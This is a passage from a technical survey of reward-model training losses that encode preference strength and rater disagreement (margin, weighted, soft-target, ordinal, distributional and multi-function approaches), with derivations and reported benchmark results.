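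The break-even chance is the gap between middling and bad divided by the gap between good and bad. Only this ratio matters, so the argument doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utilities. Agreement margins get the ratio wrong because raters made mistakes equally often on both pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues open their case for learning preference strength with a gamble of this kind. They acknowledge that if the outcome of every choice is certain, the best choice depends only on the order of the outcomes.

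### Strength as evidence about unseen pairs

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that preference strength helps a reward model generalise even where nothing is uncertain. Suppose raters strongly prefer A to C and slightly prefer A to B. If "strongly" means a score gap of 3 and "slightly" a gap of 1, B must score 2 above C, although nobody compared them. From the binary labels alone, B could be better or worse than C. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) similarly argues that the plain Bradley–Terry loss is sensitive to noisy data and weak on unseen cases, and that training should also capture the distance between responses.

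The inference about B and C holds only if both preference strengths are on the same scale. It fails if the rater who compared A with C says "much better" about everything.

Strength labels might also improve a model by reducing label noise, which has little to do with intensity. A rater who finds one answer much better is less likely to have picked it by mistake, so giving strong labels more weight makes the training data more reliable. Someone who wants margins to reflect agreement would welcome that too, so a gain in accuracy from strength labels is weak evidence that the margins now measure how much people care.

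### Subtracting a margin inside the loss

Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) chose between four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta turned the level into a number s and subtracted it inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − s)

One version set s to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels, and another to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. (Padmakumar and colleagues borrowed this formula for their offset.)

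The margin term improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs where the responses clearly differed. The finished model picked the raters' choice on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's helpfulness test set, and on 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% at the three weaker levels of preference. However, *Llama 2* reports that raters agree more on clearly different pairs, so training without the term would have given those pairs larger margins anyway.

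To see what the term does to the fitted margin, take one pair again. A share p of raters choose A, the rest choose B, and everybody states the same strength s. With m as the margin of A over B, the average loss is

L(m) = −p log σ(m − s) − (1 − p) log σ(−m − s)

and its slope is zero where

p σ(s − m) = (1 − p) σ(s + m)

At s = 0 this gives back the log-odds. At a 60% agreement rate, the solution is 0.41 for s = 0, 0.73 for s = 1, 1.40 for s = 2 and 2.32 for s = 3. An even split gives 0 for every s. When s is large and A has the majority, the solution is close to

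m ≈ s + log((2p − 1)/(1 − p))

The margin is roughly the stated strength plus a term that depends on agreement, and nobody can recover the two parts from their sum. A margin of 2.32 could mean that 60% of raters prefer a response and all raters feel strongly, or that 82% prefer it and all raters feel only slightly. The margin is also very sensitive to small majorities. Among raters who all state s = 3, it is 0 at 50% agreement and 1.55 at 55%.

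If A's supporters have strength s₁ and B's have strength s₂, a change of variable shows that the margin equals its value when both sides have the average strength, plus half of s₁ − s₂. When 60% slightly prefer A (s₁ = 1) and 40% strongly prefer B (s₂ = 3), the margin is 1.40 − 1 = 0.40, almost exactly what the plain loss gives without strength labels.

Meta later dropped the margin term from its training objective. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the term's benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. This fits the idea that preference strength mostly makes up for scarce labels, though the evidence is a short remark about one developer's data.

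Other developers kept a margin in the loss but stopped asking raters for it. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human annotation. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists several variants that its developers tried, some with one fixed margin for all pairs and one with a temperature that divides the score difference. A fixed margin adds no information about how strongly raters prefer a response, and a temperature T only multiplies every log-odds by T. These losses widen the margins, but the margins still encode agreement.

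### Weighting the loss by strength

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −s log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here s is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They describe this as sampling strong pairs repeatedly, and for whole-number strengths it is the same as entering a "much better" label three times. The single-pair derivation from the plain loss then carries over, with weighted votes in place of votes:

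m = log( p s₁ / ((1 − p) s₂) )

If both sides feel equally strongly, the strengths cancel. When 60% of raters prefer A, the margin is 0.41 whether all the preferences are slight or all are strong. If the 60% slightly prefer A and the other 40% strongly prefer B, the margin is log(0.6/1.2) = −0.69, so B scores higher even though only a minority prefers it. This could not happen with the margin loss on the same pair.

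From the intensity point of view, the margin's sign is now right, because it is positive exactly when p s₁ exceeds (1 − p) s₂, that is, when the average stated strength favours A. Its size is not, because the margin is the logarithm of a ratio, while an average benefit is a difference. Doubling everyone's strength doubles the average benefit but does not change the margin. The misplaced comma, where 98% slightly prefer the correct text, keeps its margin of 3.89. If the 70% who want the warning about combining medicines want it strongly, and the other 30% slightly prefer the shorter answer, the warning's margin rises from 0.85 to 1.95, still half of the comma's.

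The weights also set a limit on how large a majority a strong minority can overturn. With weights from 1 to 3, the limit is 75%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier reward model called INF-ORM whose developers had GPT-4o judge the strengths. These raise the limit to 91%. *AdaJudge* (2026) takes the square root of the preference magnitude, inside a loss that also plays down easy pairs. On a scale from 1 to 3, square roots alone would lower the limit to 63%. Nothing in the labels favours one of these limits over the others, and whether a strong minority should win at all is a moral question. (Readers of these papers should also watch the names. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls its weighted loss the "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", which is what other papers call Meta's.)

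### When each pair has only one strength

The formula with s₁ and s₂ assumes that the training set contains each rater's label. Wang and colleagues instead trained on one combined strength per pair, and their method of combining the ratings removes almost all of the disagreement.

Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3, with no 0, so they had to prefer one response. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings spanned more than two points and the 22% whose average rounded to 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

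Two ratings on opposite sides of this scale are at least two points apart, so the only mixed trios left after the first filter consist of 1s and −1s. These average 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the second filter removes them. As a result, in every remaining pair with three ratings kept, all three raters picked the same response.

If a pair has five ratings of 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, where positive numbers favour A, entering each rating separately into the weighted loss would give a margin of log(3/6) = −0.69, in favour of B. The combined label, however, is "A is slightly better", which doesn't record the disagreement.

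Training treats a pair with a single label as unanimous, so the plain, margin and weighted losses all push its margin up without limit. Preference strength still affects which pairs the network fits most closely when it can't fit them all, since a weight of 3 has the same effect as a pair that occurs three times as often. It also settles conflicts between similar pairs. Suppose 60% of a group of pairs slightly favour the longer answer, 40% strongly favour the shorter one, and the network can't tell these pairs apart. With weights of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones, the longer answer gets a margin of −0.69. These opposing votes come from different prompts, because a single label per pair doesn't record disagreement between raters about the same prompt.

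Wang and colleagues measure annotator agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It was 0.489 for the raw ratings, which they call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only similar ratings and removed the widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros. They take the rise as a sign of reliable data, but much of it comes from the filtering, because discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa.

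### How the losses compared

Wang and colleagues used these data to compare the three losses on the same prompts and responses. They trained reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They repeated the comparison starting from a model that already scored 93.0, which they had first trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses.

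| Loss | Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss came first both times, and it was the only one that improved on the helpfulness model. The gaps are about one point, and the scores are biased upward because Wang and colleagues tested four saved versions from each run on RewardBench and reported the best. The order also varies by category. From the first starting point, the plain loss did best on reasoning (97.9, against 96.0 for the weighted loss) and the margin loss did best on safety, while the weighted loss did best mainly on the hardest chat prompts.

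RewardBench measures only accuracy, so a better score can't show that a margin of 3 now stands for a stronger preference than a margin of 1. Hiding rater disagreement also raises the score on a benchmark with one accepted winner per pair. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread ratings, the best score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and when they also used all the ratings, it fell to 92.3.

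They also tried the three losses in direct preference optimization, and write that the weighted version did best, which they say underlines the importance of modelling preference strength. On MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of ten, the weighted version scored 8.74, the plain version 8.66 and the margin version 8.58. On the two tests with error estimates, the three scored about the same. The plain, margin and weighted versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on one, with standard errors of about 1.7, and 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the other.

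They attribute the margin loss's weaker results to its penalizing correct predictions. If a rater said "much better" and the model ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They worry that such a large loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. For that pair it can't, because both losses push the margin up by similar amounts (their slopes are −0.88 and −0.81). Any harm would have to come through other pairs that share features with this one.

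They also make a better argument for weights, that strength is a sign of reliability because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. A loss that learns mostly from strong labels would therefore be less exposed to errors. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on the ranking of stated strengths from another dataset and gained 0.6 points over the plain loss on a newer version of RewardBench, but the difference was not statistically significant.

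### Soft targets computed from strength

The margin and weighted losses have no finite minimum on a unanimous pair, so the margin doesn't settle at the preference strength a rater reports. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by changing the training target. If the quality gap between two responses is s, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of σ(γs) that a rater will choose the better one, where the constant γ sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. The method trains on this probability as a soft label.

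The loss is again minimized where σ(m) equals the target, so the fitted margin is γs and triples when the gap triples. Of the losses described so far, only this one makes the margin converge to the strength when each pair has one combined strength.

With several raters who disagree, the margin is the log-odds of the average target:

m = logit( p σ(γs₁) + (1 − p)(1 − σ(γs₂)) )

With γ = 1, a population where 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B gets a margin of −0.17. When γ is small, σ is nearly linear over the relevant range, and the margin approaches γ times the average signed strength, p s₁ − (1 − p) s₂. If stated strengths were proportional to utility differences, this average would be proportional to the difference in expected utility. When γ is large, σ levels off at high strengths, so very strong preferences count for less than their stated size.

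In their experiments, the gap for one dataset is the difference between two GPT-4 scores out of ten. For the other, it is based on the difference in net votes between two Reddit replies, which reflects how many people liked a reply more than how much they liked it. Neither gap comes from people stating how strongly they preferred a reply. They chose γ by validation accuracy.

They compared the method with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) on Gemma models. After training on the GPT-4 marks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with the method and 7.40 with ordinary DPO. After training on the Reddit data, it scored 7.23 and 6.49 respectively. The latter was below the model's score of 6.84 before preference training. In reward models, the soft targets raised the RewardBench average from 63.6 to 65.7 for the small model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for the larger one, although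 the larger one lost six points on reasoning.

Two checks suggest that the size of the gap matters and that softening the targets isn't enough. Subtracting the same constant, 0.1 or 0.2, from every target gave 7.12 on the GPT-4 data, below the ordinary method. Discarding pairs with small gaps also did worse there, at 7.07 or lower. Discarding them helped on the Reddit data, but the best result was 7.08, still below 7.23.

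Kim and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were better calibrated, which is what a supporter of agreement margins would test. The average calibration error, measured mostly on human preference data, was 0.10 instead of 0.20.

Developers who have raters' stated preference strengths often pick the training targets by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme with target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of preference strength. These imply margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the margin for the strongest level is almost five times that for the weakest. That ratio follows from a choice of round numbers, and presumably nobody measured it.

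### Learning the boundaries between levels

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three approaches lack a model of how people assign strength ratings, and that developers have to guess the numbers. They borrow one from statistics, ordinal regression. A rater's impression of a pair is the reward margin plus random noise, and boundaries along the number line determine which level she reports. Training learns the boundaries together with the scores. The probability that her rating lies above a boundary b is

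P(rating above b) = σ(m − b)

and the probability of a particular level is the difference between the values at its two edges. Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in A's favour, with their mirror images in B's. A margin of 1 then predicts that 12% of raters will call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better, that 20% will see no difference, and that 18% will prefer B. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the level that the rater reported.

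This model also explains the form of Meta's margin loss, which is therefore less arbitrary than Afsharrad and colleagues suggest, though its numbers are still guesses. The top level has no upper bound, so its probability is σ(m − 3), and the loss on a "much better" label is the margin loss with s = 3. Meta's loss treats every rating as "at least this much better", and the ordinal model adds "but less than the next level".

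It also inherits a weakness from Meta's loss. With those boundaries, a population where 60% find A much better and 40% find B much better still gets a margin of 2.32. The model describes opinion on a pair with one margin and a fixed spread around it. It can't represent two opposed camps, so it fits the extreme ratings with an extreme margin.

They also test an all-threshold loss, which adds up a penalty for every boundary that the margin is on the wrong side of. Its fitted margin has a simple meaning. For each boundary b, the slope of the loss contains σ(m − b) minus the share of ratings above b. Setting the total to zero gives

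sum over b of σ(m − b) = average number of boundaries below a rating

The right-hand side is the average rating plus a constant, and the left-hand side rises with m. The margin therefore depends on the raters only through their average rating, and it rises with that average.

Training can make the scores and boundaries grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores place every training pair between the right boundaries, scaling up all scores and boundaries by the same factor lowers the loss. They add a penalty on the size of the boundaries to stop this. For a network that fits its data closely, the size of the margins then depends partly on how strong a penalty the developer chooses.

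They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on two of NVIDIA's preference datasets, and tested each on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. They describe the results as consistently competitive or superior. Their best method, which assumes symmetric boundaries, beat the best of the margin, weighted and hand-set soft-label losses in seven of the twelve comparisons, including three of the six on RewardBench.

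In a separate comparison, it made 282 errors on RewardBench and the plain loss made 433. Its average margin on errors was also 87% smaller, but a penalty that shrinks the boundaries also shrinks the scores, so raw margins from the two models aren't comparable. The plain loss may also have been at a disadvantage, because all these models trained for eight passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that a Bradley–Terry model overfits their version of it after one pass.

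The most relevant test measures how well the model predicts the strength that raters stated. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives about 85% for the second figure, also on held-out data.) The best model trained with an older loss, with boundaries fitted after training, came within one level 48.7% of the time. About 55% of the pairs in Wang and colleagues' data have a combined rating of −1, 0 or 1. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a model that always answered "no difference" would come within one level about 55% of the time, more often than any model trained with the older losses. The ordinal model learns something about stated strength, but its lead over a constant guess is moderate.

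### Five pairs under every loss

The table shows the margin each loss gives on pairs with known raters, if every rater's label is in the training set. A "slight" preference has a strength of 1 and a "strong" one has a strength of 3. The soft targets use γ = 1, and the two ordinal losses use the boundaries above, which a real model would learn.

| | 60% slight, 40% slight | 60% strong, 40% strong | 60% slight, 40% strong | Comma: 98% slight, 2% slight | Medicines: 70% strong, 30% slight |
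|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated strength | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.96 | 1.80 |
| Plain loss | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.89 | 0.85 |
| Margin loss | 0.73 | 2.32 | 0.40 | 4.87 | 3.31 |
| Weighted loss | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 3.89 | 1.95 |
| Soft targets | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Ordinal, probability of level | 0.23 | 2.32 | −0.51 | 0.97 | 3.34 |
| Ordinal, all thresholds | 0.23 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.15 | 2.31 |

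Only the soft targets and the all-threshold loss rank the five pairs by average stated strength. The margin and weighted losses, the two most common ways to use strength ratings, still rank the comma pair above the drug-interaction pair. The probability version of the ordinal model ranks those two correctly, but it gives the pair with a 60–40 split and equally strong feelings on both sides more than twice the margin of the comma pair.

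The table is based on the assumptions that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better" and that all raters mean the same thing by "much better". Without those assumptions, the top row doesn't measure intensity either.

The all-threshold loss, which tracks average preference strength most closely, scored below the probability version with symmetric boundaries in nine of Afsharrad and colleagues' twelve comparisons. This is little evidence against the loss, because the benchmarks measure only which response scores higher. A direct test would compare predicted gaps with true utility gaps, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that real preference datasets generally don't include the true gaps.

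## The case for reporting both: distributions of reward and sets of reward functions

Training on stated preference strengths puts more information into a margin, but the margin is still one number and can't show both how many raters agree and how strongly they feel. To keep agreement and intensity apart, some researchers have the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each response, so that the average and the spread are separate numbers. Others train several reward functions and count how many favour a response.

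Either change is worth the trouble only if raters often disagree, and disagree about things that matter to them.

### How often raters disagree, and how strongly

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) counted such cases in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judge each pair, and each either calls a tie or says which response is better and whether it is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between one rater's two scores as her preference, slight if it was 1 and significant if it was 2 or more. They used the raw annotations of about 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement pairs left out of the dataset's original release.

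A pair counts as diverging if its raters picked different winners, unless all their answers were ties or slight preferences. Raters diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A single reward number loses the most information on pairs where each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, which make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Some of this divergence must be error. If every rater would pick the same response but 5% of their clicks are mistakes, at least one of four raters will dissent on about 19% of pairs. To find out how much is error, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

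| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In a typical case, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response gives 356 words of considerations, and the other leaves the choice to personal taste in 53 words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual raters' preferences, and that over 75% involve matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

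The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes by reading each pair, since the raters didn't explain their choices. A rater who sees two responses of different lengths may have no settled view about length, and might choose differently the next day. The study didn't show raters the same pairs again, which would have separated firm preferences from passing ones.

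### Ordinary reward models miss the divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured the gap between the models' scores for the two responses on 500 held-out pairs. For Bradley–Terry models, they report the probability the model gives to the response it scores higher. On MultiPref, this probability averaged 0.79 for a model trained on majority labels on agreed pairs, where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 0.66 on pairs that most raters called ties. Training on every rater's label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. Majority voting therefore inflated the probabilities, though 0.67 is also low for pairs with no dissent.

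Reward gaps on diverging pairs resembled those on agreed pairs even when the models had trained on every label. A regression model trained on aggregated ratings to predict 1–5 helpfulness scores showed the same pattern. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, compared with 0.86 on agreed ties.

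A second test measured how well a small margin identifies a strongly divided pair. The metric was AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry and regression models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.494 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400. With roughly 55 strongly divided pairs among 500, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these results are indistinguishable from chance. Nemotron's score is low enough to suggest that it tends to give divided pairs larger margins than other pairs.

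This result is a problem for the agreement view as well as the intensity view. In theory, a Bradley–Terry margin is close to 0 on an evenly divided pair and large on an agreed one, so margins that tracked each pair's agreement rate would have passed the test easily. The models evidently didn't learn the rate pair by pair. Their margins average over whatever pairs the network treats alike, and a network of this size, trained on some 10,000 pairs, seems not to distinguish the kinds of difference that split people. This is a failure of learning, and adding a second output doesn't automatically fix it. Even a perfect agreement margin, however, couldn't distinguish a strongly divided pair from one that all the raters call a tie.

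Automated judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the judging prompt from Chatbot Arena's Arena-Hard benchmark, which allows ties, and counted how often it chose a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

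The judge was as decisive about the pairs that split people most as about the pairs on which they agreed.

### A spread of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each response. The distribution describes how the response's utility varies with hidden context, which may be the rater, her mood, or the instruction she was following. It doesn't describe uncertainty from limited data, so it would stay wide for a divisive response even with unlimited data.

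They give two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the reward is normally distributed. If the rewards of A and B are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)². The probability that A's reward is the higher one is then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

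where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The loss on a label that favours A is minus the logarithm of this probability. If both spreads are fixed at the same constant, this becomes Thurstone's model.

On one pair, only the ratio of the gap to the spread matters, just as only the ratio of utility difference to noise matters in the Bradley–Terry model. The model can learn about the spread only from how a response fares against many others. Suppose responses A and B both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, and response C has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Then A and B each beat the other half the time, but C beats A 99.8% of the time and B only 74% of the time. Ordinary scores can't reproduce this, because A and B would need equal scores, and C would then have to beat both equally often. (How far such patterns pin down both numbers is a question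 for the section on what comparison data can identify.)

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced reward levels between 0 and 1. The chance that A beats B is the probability that A's level is higher, plus half the probability that the levels are equal. This version can represent two camps directly, with half the probability near 1 and half near 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that training was more stable with a small bonus for spreading the probabilities out, which also tends to make the fitted distributions somewhat wider than the labels alone would.

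From either version a developer can compute a summary for a whole dataset, called the explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

The value of r² is near 1 when rewards differ mainly because the responses differ, and near 0 when most of the variation comes from hidden context. If mean rewards have a variance of 4 across responses and the reward for a typical response has a variance of 1, r² is 0.8.

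"Distributional Preference Learning" tests its method on an artificial problem with known utilities. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 is worth a to everybody, while an option a above 0.8 is worth 2a if a hidden coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Every option is worth a on average, so the best is 1. The fitted scores of an ordinary reward model tracked the Borda count, as the theory predicts. The Borda count of option 1 is 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45, so an ordinary score for option 1 would look like that of a mediocre option that everyone values alike. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread.

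### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

The larger experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction the raters followed, so that instruction is hidden context. It could almost be inferred from the prompts, however, because the harmlessness half consists largely of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time when both followed the same criterion. The disagreement in the final dataset is thus partly engineered, and it comes from mixing two instructions rather than from people with different values.

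Explained variance (r²) was lower on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels than on either set alone, as it should be. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models give very different values for the same dataset, r² is useful for comparing datasets under one model but means little as an absolute figure.

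Next they tested the models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. Each prompt came with a safe response and a jailbroken one that answered the request. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model scored the jailbroken response higher, and the model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The distributional models appear twice, once with responses ranked by mean reward and once by the 0.01-quantile, the value that the reward falls below with 1% probability.

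| Model | Training labels | Jailbroken response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

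The main result is the fall in the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, or from 47 prompts to 25. Raters who look for helpfulness score a jailbroken response high and raters who look for harm score it low, so its reward distribution is wide. Scoring responses by the low end of their distributions therefore penalizes it. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the 0.01-quantile is μ − 2.33s. A jailbroken response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 would score −1.33, below a refusal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which would score −0.66.

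In the rows ranked by the mean, which is the ordinary way to use a reward model, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Learning the distribution therefore did not improve safety by itself, and all of the gain came from the choice of how to use it. For the mean-and-variance model, that gain over the standard model is also small, 38 prompts against 47, and could easily be chance.

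### Fitting the whole range of ratings

Zhang and colleagues tried the same mean-and-variance loss on human disagreement, but its accuracy in predicting raters' choices on MultiPref was 0.533, barely better than chance. They suspected that it did poorly because it ignores ties and treats a slight preference like a significant one, and because it assumes that a rater's opinions of the two responses are independent.

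Their replacement uses all the ratings on a pair. As in ordinal regression, cutoffs turn a reward difference into an answer. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. The model predicts the share of raters who will give each answer, and training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and observed shares.

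The ordinal models in the previous section used one fixed spread for every pair, which is why they couldn't represent two opposed camps. Here the spread varies. Take two pairs whose mean difference is 0, both of which would have a Bradley–Terry margin of 0:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
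| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The model can now distinguish indifference from division. Because the boundaries are fixed in units of stated strength, the mean difference also has a definite scale, whereas multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten left the earlier loss unchanged. The bell curve still fits extreme division poorly. If 60% of raters significantly prefer A, 40% significantly prefer B and nobody is in between, the fit keeps improving however large the spread gets. The mean difference grows with the spread, so a 60–40 split can produce a very large one.

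To relax the independence assumption, they add a correlation ρ between the two rewards, which reduces the variance of the difference to s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρs(A)s(B). This matters for nearly identical responses. Suppose raters compare two copies of a provocative essay, one of which has a typo. Their opinions of the essay vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3, but 98% of them prefer the clean copy. If the rewards were independent, the means would have to be 8.7 apart to produce that rate. With a correlation of 0.99, a gap of 0.87 is enough. But Zhang and colleagues estimate ρ from the share of raters who call the pair a tie, scaled by a constant, and hardly anyone would call this pair a tie. So their correction works for nearly identical responses when raters say they can't choose, but fails when raters agree on a trivial difference.

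They also trained a classifier for HelpSteer2 that predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measure disagreement by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so the result is high only when some raters are likely to give the lowest score and others the highest.

The mean-and-variance models detect divided pairs by computing |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(s(A) + s(B)), with the weight λ tuned on separate data. A low value means the pair is probably divided.

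| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier | not applicable | not applicable | 0.659 | 0.648 |

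The KL-trained model predicts choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model and also detects some of the pairs that divide annotators, so a developer can switch to it without doing worse on the usual measure. On HelpSteer2, though, it is hardly better at detecting those pairs than a model trained with the earlier loss (0.582 against 0.573), and most of its improvement there is in accuracy.

An AUROC of 0.615 reflects a real signal, but one too weak to decide how to treat any particular pair. If a developer flags the 10% of MultiPref pairs that look most divided, about one in five of them will have significant preferences on both sides, compared with one in nine pairs picked at random. This estimate assumes that the detection scores of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of the same width.

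The KL loss also needs several raters per pair who report ties and preference strengths, which most preference datasets lack. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer can collect such ratings for one dataset and let the model predict the spread elsewhere, which costs less than annotating every pair several times. That argument is sound if the predictions carry over to new kinds of prompt, but their tests used held-out pairs from the same datasets.

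### Counting reward functions instead of measuring a margin

A distribution for each response leaves out how opinions go together. If A and B both have wide spreads, nothing in the two distributions shows whether the people who love A are the ones who hate B. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira keep that information by training a set of ordinary reward functions, each of which ranks all the responses in its own consistent way. Each function j has a weight α(j), and the weights add up to 1. The set's predicted agreement rate for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

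predicted rate = sum over j of α(j) × [1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0]

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this predicted rate and the true one, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε. The set now represents agreement as a share of votes. The definition doesn't depend on the size of each function's margin, so the margin could in principle express intensity, although this work doesn't use it that way.

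A set of reward functions can reproduce agreement rates that no single list of scores can. In the circular population from the first section, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three reward functions, one for each ranking the raters hold, reproduce all the agreement rates exactly if each function is weighted by the share of raters who hold its ranking.

Pairwise preference rates do not determine the individual rankings that produced them. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and his co-authors accept this and aim for any set of reward functions that matches the pairwise rates, whether or not its members correspond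 to real groups. They acknowledge that a set calibrated on pairs may therefore be wrong about how many people would rank a response first among three or more, and that only richer data, such as full rankings, could correct it.

### How many functions, and how hard they are to find

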